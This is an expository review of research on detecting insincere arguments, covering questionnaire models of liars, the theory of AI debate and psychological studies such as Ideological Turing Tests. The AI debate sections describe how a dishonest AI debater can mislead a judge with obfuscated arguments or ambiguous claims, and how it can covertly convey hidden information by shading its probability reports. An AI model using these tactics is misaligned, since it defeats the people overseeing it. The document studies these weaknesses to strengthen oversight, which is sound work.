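Dziuda's expert can hide things but cannot lie, whereas the speaker in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Complex Questionnaires* (2014) can say anything, and the judge can check nothing. The speaker has a profile, a set of facts about himself that only he knows. The judge wants to accept him if his profile belongs to a certain group and reject him otherwise. She gives him a questionnaire of yes-or-no questions about his profile and accepts his answers only if an honest person in the group would have given the same ones. Honest people need no strategy, because answering truthfully always gets them the right decision.

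A liar ignores his real profile and tries to produce answers that the judge will accept. He does not know the set of accepted answers, but he notices some patterns in it. A liar of rank 0 notices only that every accepted set has the same answer to some question. A liar of rank 1 also notices patterns such as "whoever says no to the first question says yes to the third". In general, a liar of rank d notices when the answers to d questions settle the answer to another. He then picks at random from all the sets of answers that fit the patterns he has noticed, so his chance of success is

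number of accepted sets of answers / number of sets that fit the patterns.

Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a committee looking for scholars who are interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the committee asks about each field directly, it accepts four sets of answers: yes to all three fields, or yes to any two and no to the third. A liar of rank 1 notices that in every accepted set, a no to one field comes with a yes to the other two. Only the four accepted sets fit that pattern, so he always succeeds.

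The committee could instead ask whether he knows three books, one bridging law and economics, one law and history, and one economics and history. Scholars know a book only if they are interested in both its fields. Someone interested in all three fields knows all three books, and someone interested in exactly two knows one. The committee now accepts either three yeses or exactly one. No single answer determines another, so the liar of rank 1 notices no connection between them and guesses among all eight possible sets of answers. Four of these are accepted, so his chance of being accepted falls to 1/2.

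The committee can reduce the liar's chance of success further by adding four questions, each describing exactly one acceptable profile, such as "law and economics but not history". The liar notices that a yes to any of these determines all the other answers. But if he says no to all four, he can't detect his mistake from the patterns he sees, and he may answer the three book questions in any of eight ways. Twelve sets of answers fit the patterns and only four are accepted, so his chance is 1/3.

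With more acceptable profiles, the judge can almost eliminate successful lying. Suppose there are ten, and she asks twenty different questions of the form "Is your profile one of these five?" The same profile appears in every group of five, and together the groups cover all ten. Acceptable people can then give every combination of answers to any two of the questions, so a liar of rank 1 again notices nothing. The judge accepts at most ten of the roughly one million ways to answer twenty questions, so the liar's chance of success is about one in 100,000. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed rank, the liar's best chance falls towards zero extremely fast as the number of acceptable profiles grows.

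A longer questionnaire can help the liar. In one of their examples, adding a fourth question raises the liar's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5. The questioner has to choose questions so that the answer to one does not reveal the answer to another.

### Liars who start from the truth

In an earlier model, from Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), the judge announces her rules in advance and the liar starts from his true profile. If the profile breaks a rule, he changes the answer that the rule requires him to change and checks whether the new answers pass. If they do not, he goes back to the truth and tries another rule.

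For example, a committee wants candidates with consistent preferences among three plans, a, b and c. It asks each candidate to compare the plans in pairs, and under its rules any consistent ranking passes unless b is in the middle. One candidate's real ranking is a, b, c. This breaks a rule that anyone who prefers a to both other plans must prefer c to b. He reverses that one answer and passes, which suits the committee because his real preferences are consistent. Another candidate prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, which is inconsistent. The only rule he breaks requires him to prefer a to c. Changing that answer gives the ranking a, b, c, which the committee rejects, and he does not think of changing another. In some versions of the model, the rules lead every unsuitable speaker from one rejected answer to another, which Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies".

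They tested this idea online with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first answered three questions about their bedtime, their taste in cake and their date of birth. They then saw six rules and had to say how they would answer the same questions to qualify for a lottery, knowing that nobody could check. Of those whose original answers already satisfied the rules, 80% gave qualifying answers. So did 54% of those whom the rules guided from their original answers to acceptable ones, and 36% of the rest, who according to the model should never have succeeded. Successful participants in these three groups took a median of 125, 157 and 317 seconds respectively.

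Starting from an unhelpful truth clearly made lying harder, but the rules caught fewer liars than one would infer from the 36% success rate. Another 34% of that group repeated their original answers, which did not qualify. More than half of those who changed their answers succeeded. The extra time they needed might have exposed some of them, but a judge who reads only a transcript does not see it.

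### When the speaker reasons better than the judge

Both of Glazer and Rubinstein's results depend on the liar's limited reasoning. In the 2012 model, a fully rational speaker can always find answers that satisfy the rules. In the questionnaire model, they prove that a liar always succeeds if his rank is at least one less than the number of acceptable profiles. In the example with three fields and four acceptable profiles, rank 3 is enough to defeat any questionnaire. They write that the principal, here the judge, "would be helpless" if the liar knew the whole set of accepted answers.

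The judge could respond to a cleverer liar by asking more questions about a larger group of profiles, and a computer could design the questions. But a liar of any rank could win more easily by working out what kind of person the committee wants, say a lawyer with an interest in economics, and answering every question as that person would. His answers would then be consistent. Glazer and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming that he sees only patterns among the answers and cannot reason back to the profiles behind them. They admit that a liar who could do so would probably succeed.

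*Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021) instead models liars who forget the content of their earlier lies. This may help to explain why criminal investigators question suspects in several rounds, but a speaker with a transcript can check what he said earlier.

Better reasoning also helps the speaker in Dziuda's model, because the biased expert has to estimate how much an honest expert would probably have conceded. The better his estimate, the less the judge can learn from his concessions. Neither model, then, gives a judge a way to use consistent answers or a few small concessions to detect an insincere speaker who reasons better than she does. She can still use knowledge he cannot control, such as how many arguments a complete report should contain, or what an opponent knows he left out. AI debate relies on the opponent's knowledge.

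## What the theory of AI debate says about catching a dishonest debater

AI debate is meant for a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. Its theory starts from what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They give reasons for believing this, but think experiments are needed to tell whether it holds in any particular setting.

Theorists of debate usually call a debater dishonest if he defends a wrong answer, whether or not he believes it, as do the experimenters whom Carro and colleagues criticise. The theory is therefore mainly about exposing false claims. It also bears on insincerity, because most theorists assume the debaters know which answer is right.

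### Why a lie should be easier to refute

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but Alice says nine. The rules make her split her claim in two, so she says there are five primes up to 10 and four more from 11 to 20. Bob knows there are only four up to 10, so he challenges that half. Alice has to split it again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check herself.

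Irving and colleagues use this method on far larger ranges. If the claimed total for a range is wrong, the claimed total for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. In a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 challenges take the debaters from the total to a single number, and the judge only has to add and subtract. Alice must be ready to defend every branch of her argument, because Bob needs to find only one false branch.

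With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that she would need to read very little of the debate. If a circuit with s components can compute the answer, she needs to read at most log s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million components.

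The judge has to follow unusual rules, under which a debater loses if one flaw in her argument is proven, however good her other arguments were. She also loses if she abandons her answer. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice loses if she then switches to Hawaii. This second rule resembles Sakama's rule against self-contradiction and, like that rule, penalises an honest change of mind. Irving and colleagues accept this because they have in mind fully trained debaters, who open with the best answer they can find.

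"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment in which lying worked less well when the liar had to commit to an answer. Two programs argued about which digit appeared in a picture, revealing six pixels between them to a third program that acted as judge. The honest program won 74% of the time when the dishonest one could leave its answer open, and 89% when it had to name a digit at the start.

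The halving argument assumes that Alice's claims have fixed meanings and that Bob can always find the false half. It also requires a judge who will accept a correct step that conflicts with their own beliefs, and Irving and colleagues worry that people often won't.

### Cross-examination by separate copies

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people, using tricky physics problems such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or replied with his own, and judges lost track of which objections he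 had answered.

The team therefore made each debater support his answer with a few short claims. The opponent could object to any of them, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. This made evasion harder, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words.

For example, Alice defends her count of five primes up to 10 by saying that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second range contains only one prime, 7. Alice can choose whichever meaning avoids Bob's objection. The judge cannot simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters can also be ambiguous when they have to put difficult ideas into short statements.

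Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to save a copy of a debater as it makes a claim. The opponent can question the copy later and quote its answers to the judge. The copy has no access to the later exchange, so it can't base its answers on which meaning of the claim would now help the debater.

Suppose Bob challenges the count of two, and Alice says that "between" includes 5. She had not settled on a meaning when she made the claim, so each copy that Bob questions picks the other meaning half the time. The chance that n copies, questioned independently, all support her is

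(1/2)ⁿ,

or one in eight after three questions and about one in a thousand after ten. The team's rules let Bob ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes.

That freedom to choose can hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies give a careless answer 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. A judge who sees only that answer cannot tell it from a liar's slip, so she would do better to see all ten.

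A prepared debater decides what "between" means before she speaks, so her copies never disagree. But Bob can use her definition to choose which claim to challenge. If "between" includes 5, he points out that her ranges overlap, and if it excludes 5, he challenges the count of two. Cross-examining a prepared debater therefore helps Bob find the false claim, but it doesn't show whether she believes it.

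She could also prepare evasive answers, such as saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues expect this to weaken her case, because Bob can show the judge the evasive answer when she later relies on the claim. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed.

Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires work only if the liar fails to see how his answers fit together. Cross-examination should work even against a liar who reasons perfectly, as long as his copies cannot communicate and his opponent can find the flaw once he has committed himself.

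### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes the opponent cannot find the flaw in a dishonest debater's argument. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They found that dishonest debaters could often construct them.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that neither of them can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false, and if A is false, the false assertion is A itself. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.) She then supports each assertion with two more of the same kind, and exactly one of those four is false. After k rounds she has 2ᵏ claims, exactly one of them false.

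After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Alice can truthfully say that each is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob knows her conclusion is wrong, but he can only guess which branch to challenge in each round, so his chance of reaching the false claim is one in 1,024.

Large numbers provide another example. A quick test can prove that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none by claiming that there are none below some point and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they would have to factorise the number to say which, and no known method can factorise very large numbers quickly. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest one. They worry more about physics, where they believe they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every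 question they had studied.

The judge sees almost the same thing whether a long argument is sound or obfuscated. In both cases, one debater says that an error is very unlikely, the other says that there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step they examine is correct. An honest opponent who cannot find the flaw looks just like one attacking a sound argument. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely and checks 50 of the 1,024 steps at random. If the argument is obfuscated, she will miss the false step 95% of the time, so finding 50 correct steps should raise her estimate that the argument is sound only from 50% to 51%.

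In Takahashi and Yokohama's model, having no answer to a challenge exposed the dishonest party, but here the honest party has nothing specific to say. Alice does not believe her conclusion, but she thinks each of her claims is almost certainly true, so she has no need to contradict herself or dodge questions, and saved copies of her would give the same answers.

Barnes and Christiano considered other signs that might expose Alice, the dishonest debater. An obfuscated argument does not follow the reasoning behind her real opinion, and it is long, with many steps that must all hold. But honest arguments often have both features. An expert may trust a method because it has worked on hundreds of problems, yet have to construct a quite different argument for a layperson. Bob, her opponent, may suspect Alice's argument because of similar experience but be unable to prove it to the judge.

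### Writing everything out, or rejecting fragile arguments

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks each step as she writes it and can stop the debate at any step he disputes. The judge then examines only that step. Where people would disagree about a step, Alice gives the probability that a person would say yes.

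This works only if small errors in those probabilities have a proportionately small effect on the final answer. Alice must also be able to write out the argument in a form that a person can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that version may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates but gave Bob the easier task of estimating how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one the judge can check. Alice gains points in proportion to the errors she identifies and loses points if she gets their direction wrong.

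Suppose Alice supports her conclusion with five claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. Alice can only guess, so the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about four points. She gains very little, and the rules count this as a win for Bob. Under the older rules, she would have won because he could not find the flaw.

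The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting every claim a little. To be safe from this, an honest argument must be stable. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance

ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. If a conclusion needs all of 99 claims to be true, ρ is 99. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. Alice must also be able to answer every question that the debate might reach.

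Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. It also requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, and the bound on his work grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round. The method protects the judge on average over many questions, with no guarantee for any single one. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

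Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method for the same problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In an example like theirs, Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If she had claimed that only 50 papers support it, one mistake could reverse the result, and his chance might be only one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

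When the argument has d levels, Bob's chance of exposing a false conclusion in one debate is at least

1 / ρᵈ.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, Alice has a one in 64 chance of losing a debate if her conclusion is false. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the conclusion if Alice ever loses. Over 200 debates, the judge will catch a false conclusion about 96% of the time. With 99 claims at each split, checking the whole argument would mean examining nearly a million claims.

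Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claims are false. This is the best evidence in the theory of debate that structure can help a judge. However, it helps the judge find false conclusions rather than insincerity, because Alice would lose whether she lied about the number of papers or sincerely miscounted them.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking for judgements can do much better. The number of questions has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ. For an argument with three levels, in which all 99 claims at every split must be true, that is again close to a million. A judge therefore has no quick way to check a long, fragile argument, even with an honest opponent's help.

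### Rewards for telling the truth and for conceding

These methods assume that a debate lasts long enough to reach something the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debates that may end sooner. They call a debate truth-promoting if the correct answer wins whenever both debaters play as well as possible. In their simplest version, the world is a long list of facts, and the debaters take turns revealing one. The model excludes lies about these facts, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. After a fixed number of turns, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final opinion wins.

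Under these rules, a wrong answer can win even if neither debater says anything false about the facts. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on. The judge begins with no idea, and each debater may reveal two facts. Alice answers correctly and reveals the state of two switches, but without the third the judge still thinks the chances are even, so Bob wins by answering "50%" and revealing only unrelated facts. If each debater could reveal three facts, Alice could reveal the state of all three switches, and Bob's stalling would fail.

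The usual scoring of debates also gives a losing debater a reason to keep lying, because even a slim chance of winning is better than none. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a rule under which a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive rebuttal, loses two if the opponent rebuts him, and scores zero for conceding. Points accumulate throughout the debate.

Suppose a debater has no honest reply and considers making up a false one, which his opponent would expose if she had the chance. If p is the chance that the debate ends before she can speak, the false reply is worth on average

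1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A false reply has an expected score below zero as long as p, the chance of having the last word, is less than one half, so the debater does better to concede. If the penalty were one point instead of two, the false reply would be worth p, and lying would beat conceding whenever there was any chance of having the last word. Demski hoped that debaters would settle into giving honest answers and conceding when they had no honest reply.

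Rohin Shah objected in the comments that every statement, true or false, might have a rebuttal that convinces the judge. A debater would then concede to a lie, because she would expect her opponent to rebut any honest reply. Nothing in the structure of the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule could guarantee that debaters settle on honesty. Demski accepted this and admitted that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule. He still thought that convincing rebuttals of true statements might be harder to find, in which case training could favour honesty.

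Shah's objection also applies to Irving and colleagues' central claim. The order of attacks and answers can favour the honest side only if the judge is better at recognising true rebuttals than false ones, at least at the end of the debate. "Judge accuracy in AI debates where one side is assigned the wrong answer" covers how well judges have done in practice.

### Winning honestly with a second aim

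Even if the right answer always wins, a debater can choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can use this freedom to pursue a second aim without putting her win at risk. In the dispute about the bridge, for instance, Marsh could choose facts that prove the bridge unsafe and also make a rival contractor look negligent. The inspector would make the right decision about the bridge, but would also leave with a worse opinion of the contractor.

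Holland and colleagues worked out the mathematics for doubly-efficient debate. Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge rejects a disputed report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. Within that margin, Alice can shade her reports up or down to convey something the judge never asked about. Slight shading does not affect the outcome of the debate. She conveys very little in each report, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. It also grows with the square of the shading, so if she shades half as much, she needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

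Alice believes the position she argues for, so a judge looking for insincere argument would find none. But her reports keep erring in the same direction, and Holland and colleagues propose that her opponent look for such persistent errors by comparing reports across several steps. This limits how much information Alice can convey by shading her reports, but it gives the judge more work and would not stop her from conveying the same information in other ways.

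## Whether people can tell by reading or watching

In AI debate, an opposing debater points out flaws to the judge, but in most psychological research on lying, the judge has no such help. She reads or watches a stranger's statement, typically for about a minute, then decides whether the stranger lied. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

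Accuracy varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points after Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance differences between samples. The mean d-prime was 0.24, about the same as for the weak judge who flags 60% of insincere speakers and 50% of sincere ones.

Judges also lean towards believing people, which psychologists call truth bias. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies. Their accuracy therefore depends on how many speakers lie, and experimenters nearly always present equal numbers of lies and truths. Judges with the same habits would be right about 60% of the time if one speaker in ten lied, and about 49% of the time if nine in ten did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with these equal numbers in mind. It starts from truth-default theory, which holds that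 people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious.

Judges lose little when they cannot see or hear the speaker. Bond and DePaulo found that they did worse with silent video than with written transcripts, and about equally well with transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Being the speaker's conversation partner made no clear difference compared with looking on. Some earlier exposure to the speaker helped a little, raising accuracy from 52% to 56%. ("Whether questioning exposes a false opinion" covers interviews designed to provoke differences between liars and truth-tellers.)

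One explanation for the poor record is that people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Another is that lying produces few noticeable signs. DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues reviewed 158 possible cues in *Cues to Deception* (2003) and found that most, including eye contact, had little or no connection with lying. Liars' accounts were somewhat less plausible and less logically structured, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A judge who read one such cue perfectly and had no other evidence would be right about 55% of the time, which is close to judges' measured accuracy. Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) and concluded that weak cues matter more than false stereotypes.

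### Posing as a member of the other party

Lies about facts and feelings may differ from arguments for an opinion the speaker rejects. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of such arguments, the Ideological Turing Test. A person passes if she can argue for her opponents' view and they cannot tell her from someone who holds it.

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols ran such a test with American Democrats and Republicans in 2019 and described it in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Experimental History). They asked 902 people to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican. The party was assigned at random, so about half had to pose as members of the other party. The writers knew that readers would try to spot the posers, and they earned a bonus if most readers believed them. The researchers discarded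 a few statements that were unintelligible, copied from the internet or written for the wrong party.

Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements, some real and some posed, and guessed which were which. They could earn up to $4 for correct guesses. Across nearly 12,000 judgements, readers from both parties performed at about chance, even when judging statements from people who claimed to belong to their own party.

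Readers called too many statements real. A reluctance to accuse people of lying cannot easily explain this, because the readers knew that the researchers had told some writers to pose, and they were paid to identify those writers. Their confidence did not help separate correct judgments from mistakes, because they felt surer whenever they judged a statement real, even when it was posed.

Readers thought real and posed statements came from equally committed partisans, so the posers did not give themselves away by being lukewarm or by overacting. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. Individual writers could not predict how many readers they would convince.

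The design separates insincerity from falsehood unusually well. The question of why someone is a Democrat has no correct answer, so readers could not find the posers by working out which statements were true. But the design tests only a small part of what a judge might use in a dispute. A 100-word statement leaves little room for contradiction, and there is no opponent whose questions the writer could evade.

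### What the regression may have found

Mastroianni and colleagues tried several statistical methods on the statements to check whether real and posed ones differed in ways the readers had missed. Some methods did no better than chance, but a lasso regression, which keeps only the most useful of many possible predictors, was right about 70% of the time. They later did better by combining it with BERT, an early language model. If the regression was equally good at recognising real and posed statements, 70% corresponds to a d-prime of about 1, compared with roughly zero for the readers.

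So the real and posed statements did differ, and the readers missed the differences. The 70% figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from the most successful of several methods. The regression would also be little use for accusing anyone, since only 21% of its flags would be correct if one writer in ten were posing.

Mastroianni and colleagues do not say which features the regression relied on. It may have detected differences between how Democrats and Republicans write, rather than insincerity, because everyone who posed as a member of one party belonged to the other. The two groups may differ in age, region or religion, and they may write differently on any subject. A regression that had learned how Democrats write would identify Democrats posing as Republicans, but it would also flag a Democrat who had recently and sincerely changed sides. Researchers could test for this by comparing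 posers with recent converts.

Personal detail is another possible sign of sincerity. Someone who tried an online version of the test recognised one genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. But posers can invent such details. One person posing as a Democrat claimed to be transgender and to live in Portland, Oregon, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged the statement genuine. Mastroianni and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 48 statements in May 2024 and found that it accepted statements as genuine even more readily than the human readers did. Current models are far more capable, so this small test is a poor guide to how they would do.

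### Text classifiers and new topics

Psychologists have found differences in wording between sincere and insincere statements of opinion. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues collected true and false statements in five experiments, three of them about abortion. A program that counted words by category classified 67% of statements correctly when the topic stayed the same, and 61% overall. Liars referred to themselves less and used more words for negative emotions.

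Liars also used fewer "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without". Of these word counts, this one comes closest to measuring the structure of an argument, because people use such words to make distinctions and grant exceptions. Someone arguing for a view she rejects may qualify it less. However, counting "but" cannot show whether she conceded the points that matter most, since Holt could use the word every time she mentioned the railings.

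Judges often face topics on which nobody has already collected true and false statements. Mihalcea and Strapparava tested this situation in *The Lie Detector* (2009), using 100 true and 100 false statements on each of three topics: abortion, the death penalty and the writer's best friend. Their programs were right about 70% of the time when trained on statements about the same topic. When the programs were trained on two topics and tested on the third, accuracy fell to just under 60%, which is still better than the average human judge but removes most of the advantage over chance.

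In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained a language model, Flan-T5, on true and false opinions, memories and plans. When they trained it on opinions and tested it on other opinions, it classified roughly 80% correctly. When they trained it on two kinds of statement and tested it on the third, it did about as well as guessing. This second test was harder than Mihalcea and Strapparava's, since a false memory differs from a false opinion in more than its topic.

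These results suggest that insincere writing often contains detectable signs, but that many of them are specific to a particular topic, task or group of writers. A program can learn these signs from hundreds of labelled examples, which an inspector hearing a single dispute about a bridge doesn't have.

### Agreement with imitated arguments

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, examined whether people can give reasons that their opponents would accept. They recruited 600 people in Britain, with 100 on each side of disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, who did not know which side the writers were on, each rated 60 reasons on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

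Brand and colleagues set the pass mark at the average rating that supporters of a position gave to genuine arguments for it, rounded to the nearest point. An imitated argument passed if supporters rated it at least that highly, and between 54% and 71% did.

| Position argued for | Supporters' average rating of genuine arguments | Supporters' average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
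|---|---|---|---|
| Being vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Not being vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against the vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Staying in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

Most imitations were therefore good enough for the other side to accept. But the raters said how much they agreed with a reason, and weren't asked to guess whether its writer meant it. A vegan may agree with a reason and still suspect that a meat-eater wrote it, or disagree with a clumsy reason that another vegan wrote.

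The pass rates also don't measure how many raters the imitators fooled. The pass mark is close to the average for genuine arguments, so some genuine arguments would fail too. Judging whether 54% is high or low would require knowing how many genuine arguments pass the same test. The pass mark also varies by position. Non-vegans were so lukewarm about arguments for their own side that a vegan's imitation passed if the rater neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When Brand and colleagues required agreement, the share of vegans' imitations that passed fell from 71% to 32%.

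On average, supporters rated imitations below genuine arguments for all six positions. The gap was tiny for most positions, but imitated arguments in favour of vaccines scored three quarters of a point lower than genuine ones, or about half a standard deviation. Vaccine opponents seem to have been worse at choosing the reasons that persuade vaccine supporters.

Brand and colleagues also removed some signs that a writer did not hold the view described before the rating began. Some writers had described their opponents from outside, saying for example that "they" might be scared of needles, and the researchers changed this to "I". They deleted sarcasm and insults as well. One writer had called people idiots for fearing that vaccines would make them magnetic, and the edited version simply stated the fear in the first person. These changes made sense for a study of how well people understand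 their opponents' reasons, but in a study of detection they would have removed some of the clearest evidence. However, the writers were only listing what someone might say, and many would presumably have avoided such slips if they had been trying to pass as sincere.

In *The Straw Man Effect*, Mike Yeomans asked supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health-care reform to give arguments for both sides, and found that they were not good at reproducing the other side's case. Their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Mastroianni and colleagues, whose own participants imitated opponents better, suggest that the difference may be due to the political issue he chose or to his asking for lists of arguments instead of whole statements. The second explanation is doubtful, because Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and found that people imitated their opponents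 fairly well.

Yeomans's findings about readers, however, are consistent with those of Mastroianni and colleagues. He used language-processing programs to compare imitations with genuine arguments, and his human participants had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. In both studies, text analysis found differences that people mostly missed.

### Live debate with a pretender

Debating an opponent might expose someone who can fake a view in a prepared statement. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 153 American students debate subjects such as abortion rights and student debt in an anonymous text chat. The two students in each pair held the same view, but one defended it and the other had to argue against it while appearing sincere. They prepared for 25 minutes, using language models if they liked,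 and then debated for another 25. A further 50 students wrote essays without debating.

At least three other participants then read each exchange, chose the better argument and said which side was more likely to be pretending. A student debater earned the main bonus only by convincing most judges that their argument was better and that the other side was more likely to be pretending.

This experiment is close to what a study of insincere argument needs, because the participants' beliefs were known, the exchange was real, and judges looked for the pretender. But Gamba and colleagues do not report how often the judges were right. They were testing whether arguing for the other side reduces hostility towards it, and used the judging mainly as an incentive.

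In the study, judges considered 102 of the 203 participants authentic, but this is not evidence that the judges were guessing. If each judge names one debater in a pair as the pretender, the majority will always consider the other authentic. About half of the participants would then appear authentic however accurate the judges were.

Even a high success rate would have been hard to interpret. Of the participants, 61% called themselves liberal and 10% conservative. Both members of a pair held the same view, so the one arguing the conservative side was probably the pretender in most debates. A judge who knew what students at the university tended to think could have guessed this without reading the debate. Experimenters could remove this clue by choosing equal numbers of pairs from each side of every issue.

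The pretenders' own opinions were also less fixed than the design assumes. Immediately after the debate, 48% of them had moved from their original view towards the other side, compared with 27% of the students who had argued for what they believed. The shift persisted about two weeks later among those who answered a second survey. Some pretenders may therefore have become partly sincere while arguing. An experimenter who measures beliefs only beforehand would count them as fully insincere, and might blame the judges for failing to detect insincerity that had faded.

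### Reading belief into assigned essays

The readers in these tests did not know which writers were posing. In courts and debating contests, the audience often knows that someone else chose the speaker's side. Even then, people find it hard not to draw conclusions about what the speaker believes.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave American students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba. They told some students that the writer had chosen the side, and others that the writer had been assigned it. The students estimated the writer's true opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

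When readers thought the writer had a free choice, their average estimates were about 60 for the essay supporting Castro and 17 for the essay opposing him. When they thought the side was assigned, the estimates were about 44 and 23. Knowing about the assignment reduced the gap by only about half. This is an example of correspondence bias, the tendency to infer people's attitudes from what they do even when circumstances explain it.

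Some of this inference may be reasonable, since a writer who makes an unusually good case under instruction may be more likely than average to believe it. But Snyder and Jones (1974), in *Attitude Attribution When Behavior Is Constrained*, found the bias even in participants who had written essays for assigned sides themselves. These participants still read belief into essays that others had written under the same instructions.

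These experiments measure how readily people infer belief, not how well they tell believers from non-believers. A judge who thinks that both debaters believe their assigned positions is biased, but she may still notice that one seems less convinced than the other. To learn much from that difference, she would first need to correct her bias by expecting assigned speakers to sound sincere whether or not they believe what they say.

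In *Suspicion of Ulterior Motivation and the Correspondence Bias* (1990), Fein, Hilton and Miller gave some readers a reason to suspect that a writer had chosen his side to please a professor. Those readers drew much weaker conclusions about his real opinion, while readers who learned that the side had been assigned still tended to infer that he believed what he wrote. Asking what a speaker stands to gain seems to help a judge more than knowing that the speaker had no choice. But a motive to argue insincerely comes from the speaker's situation, which a judge who has only the exchange may not know.

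## Whether questioning exposes a false opinion

A judge who can ask questions can give a speaker a task that sincere people and liars should handle differently. For opinions, the best-studied task is to argue against the view one has stated. *Detecting true and false opinions* (Leal, Vrij and colleagues, 2010) introduced this as the Devil's Advocate approach, and the same research group has tested it since.

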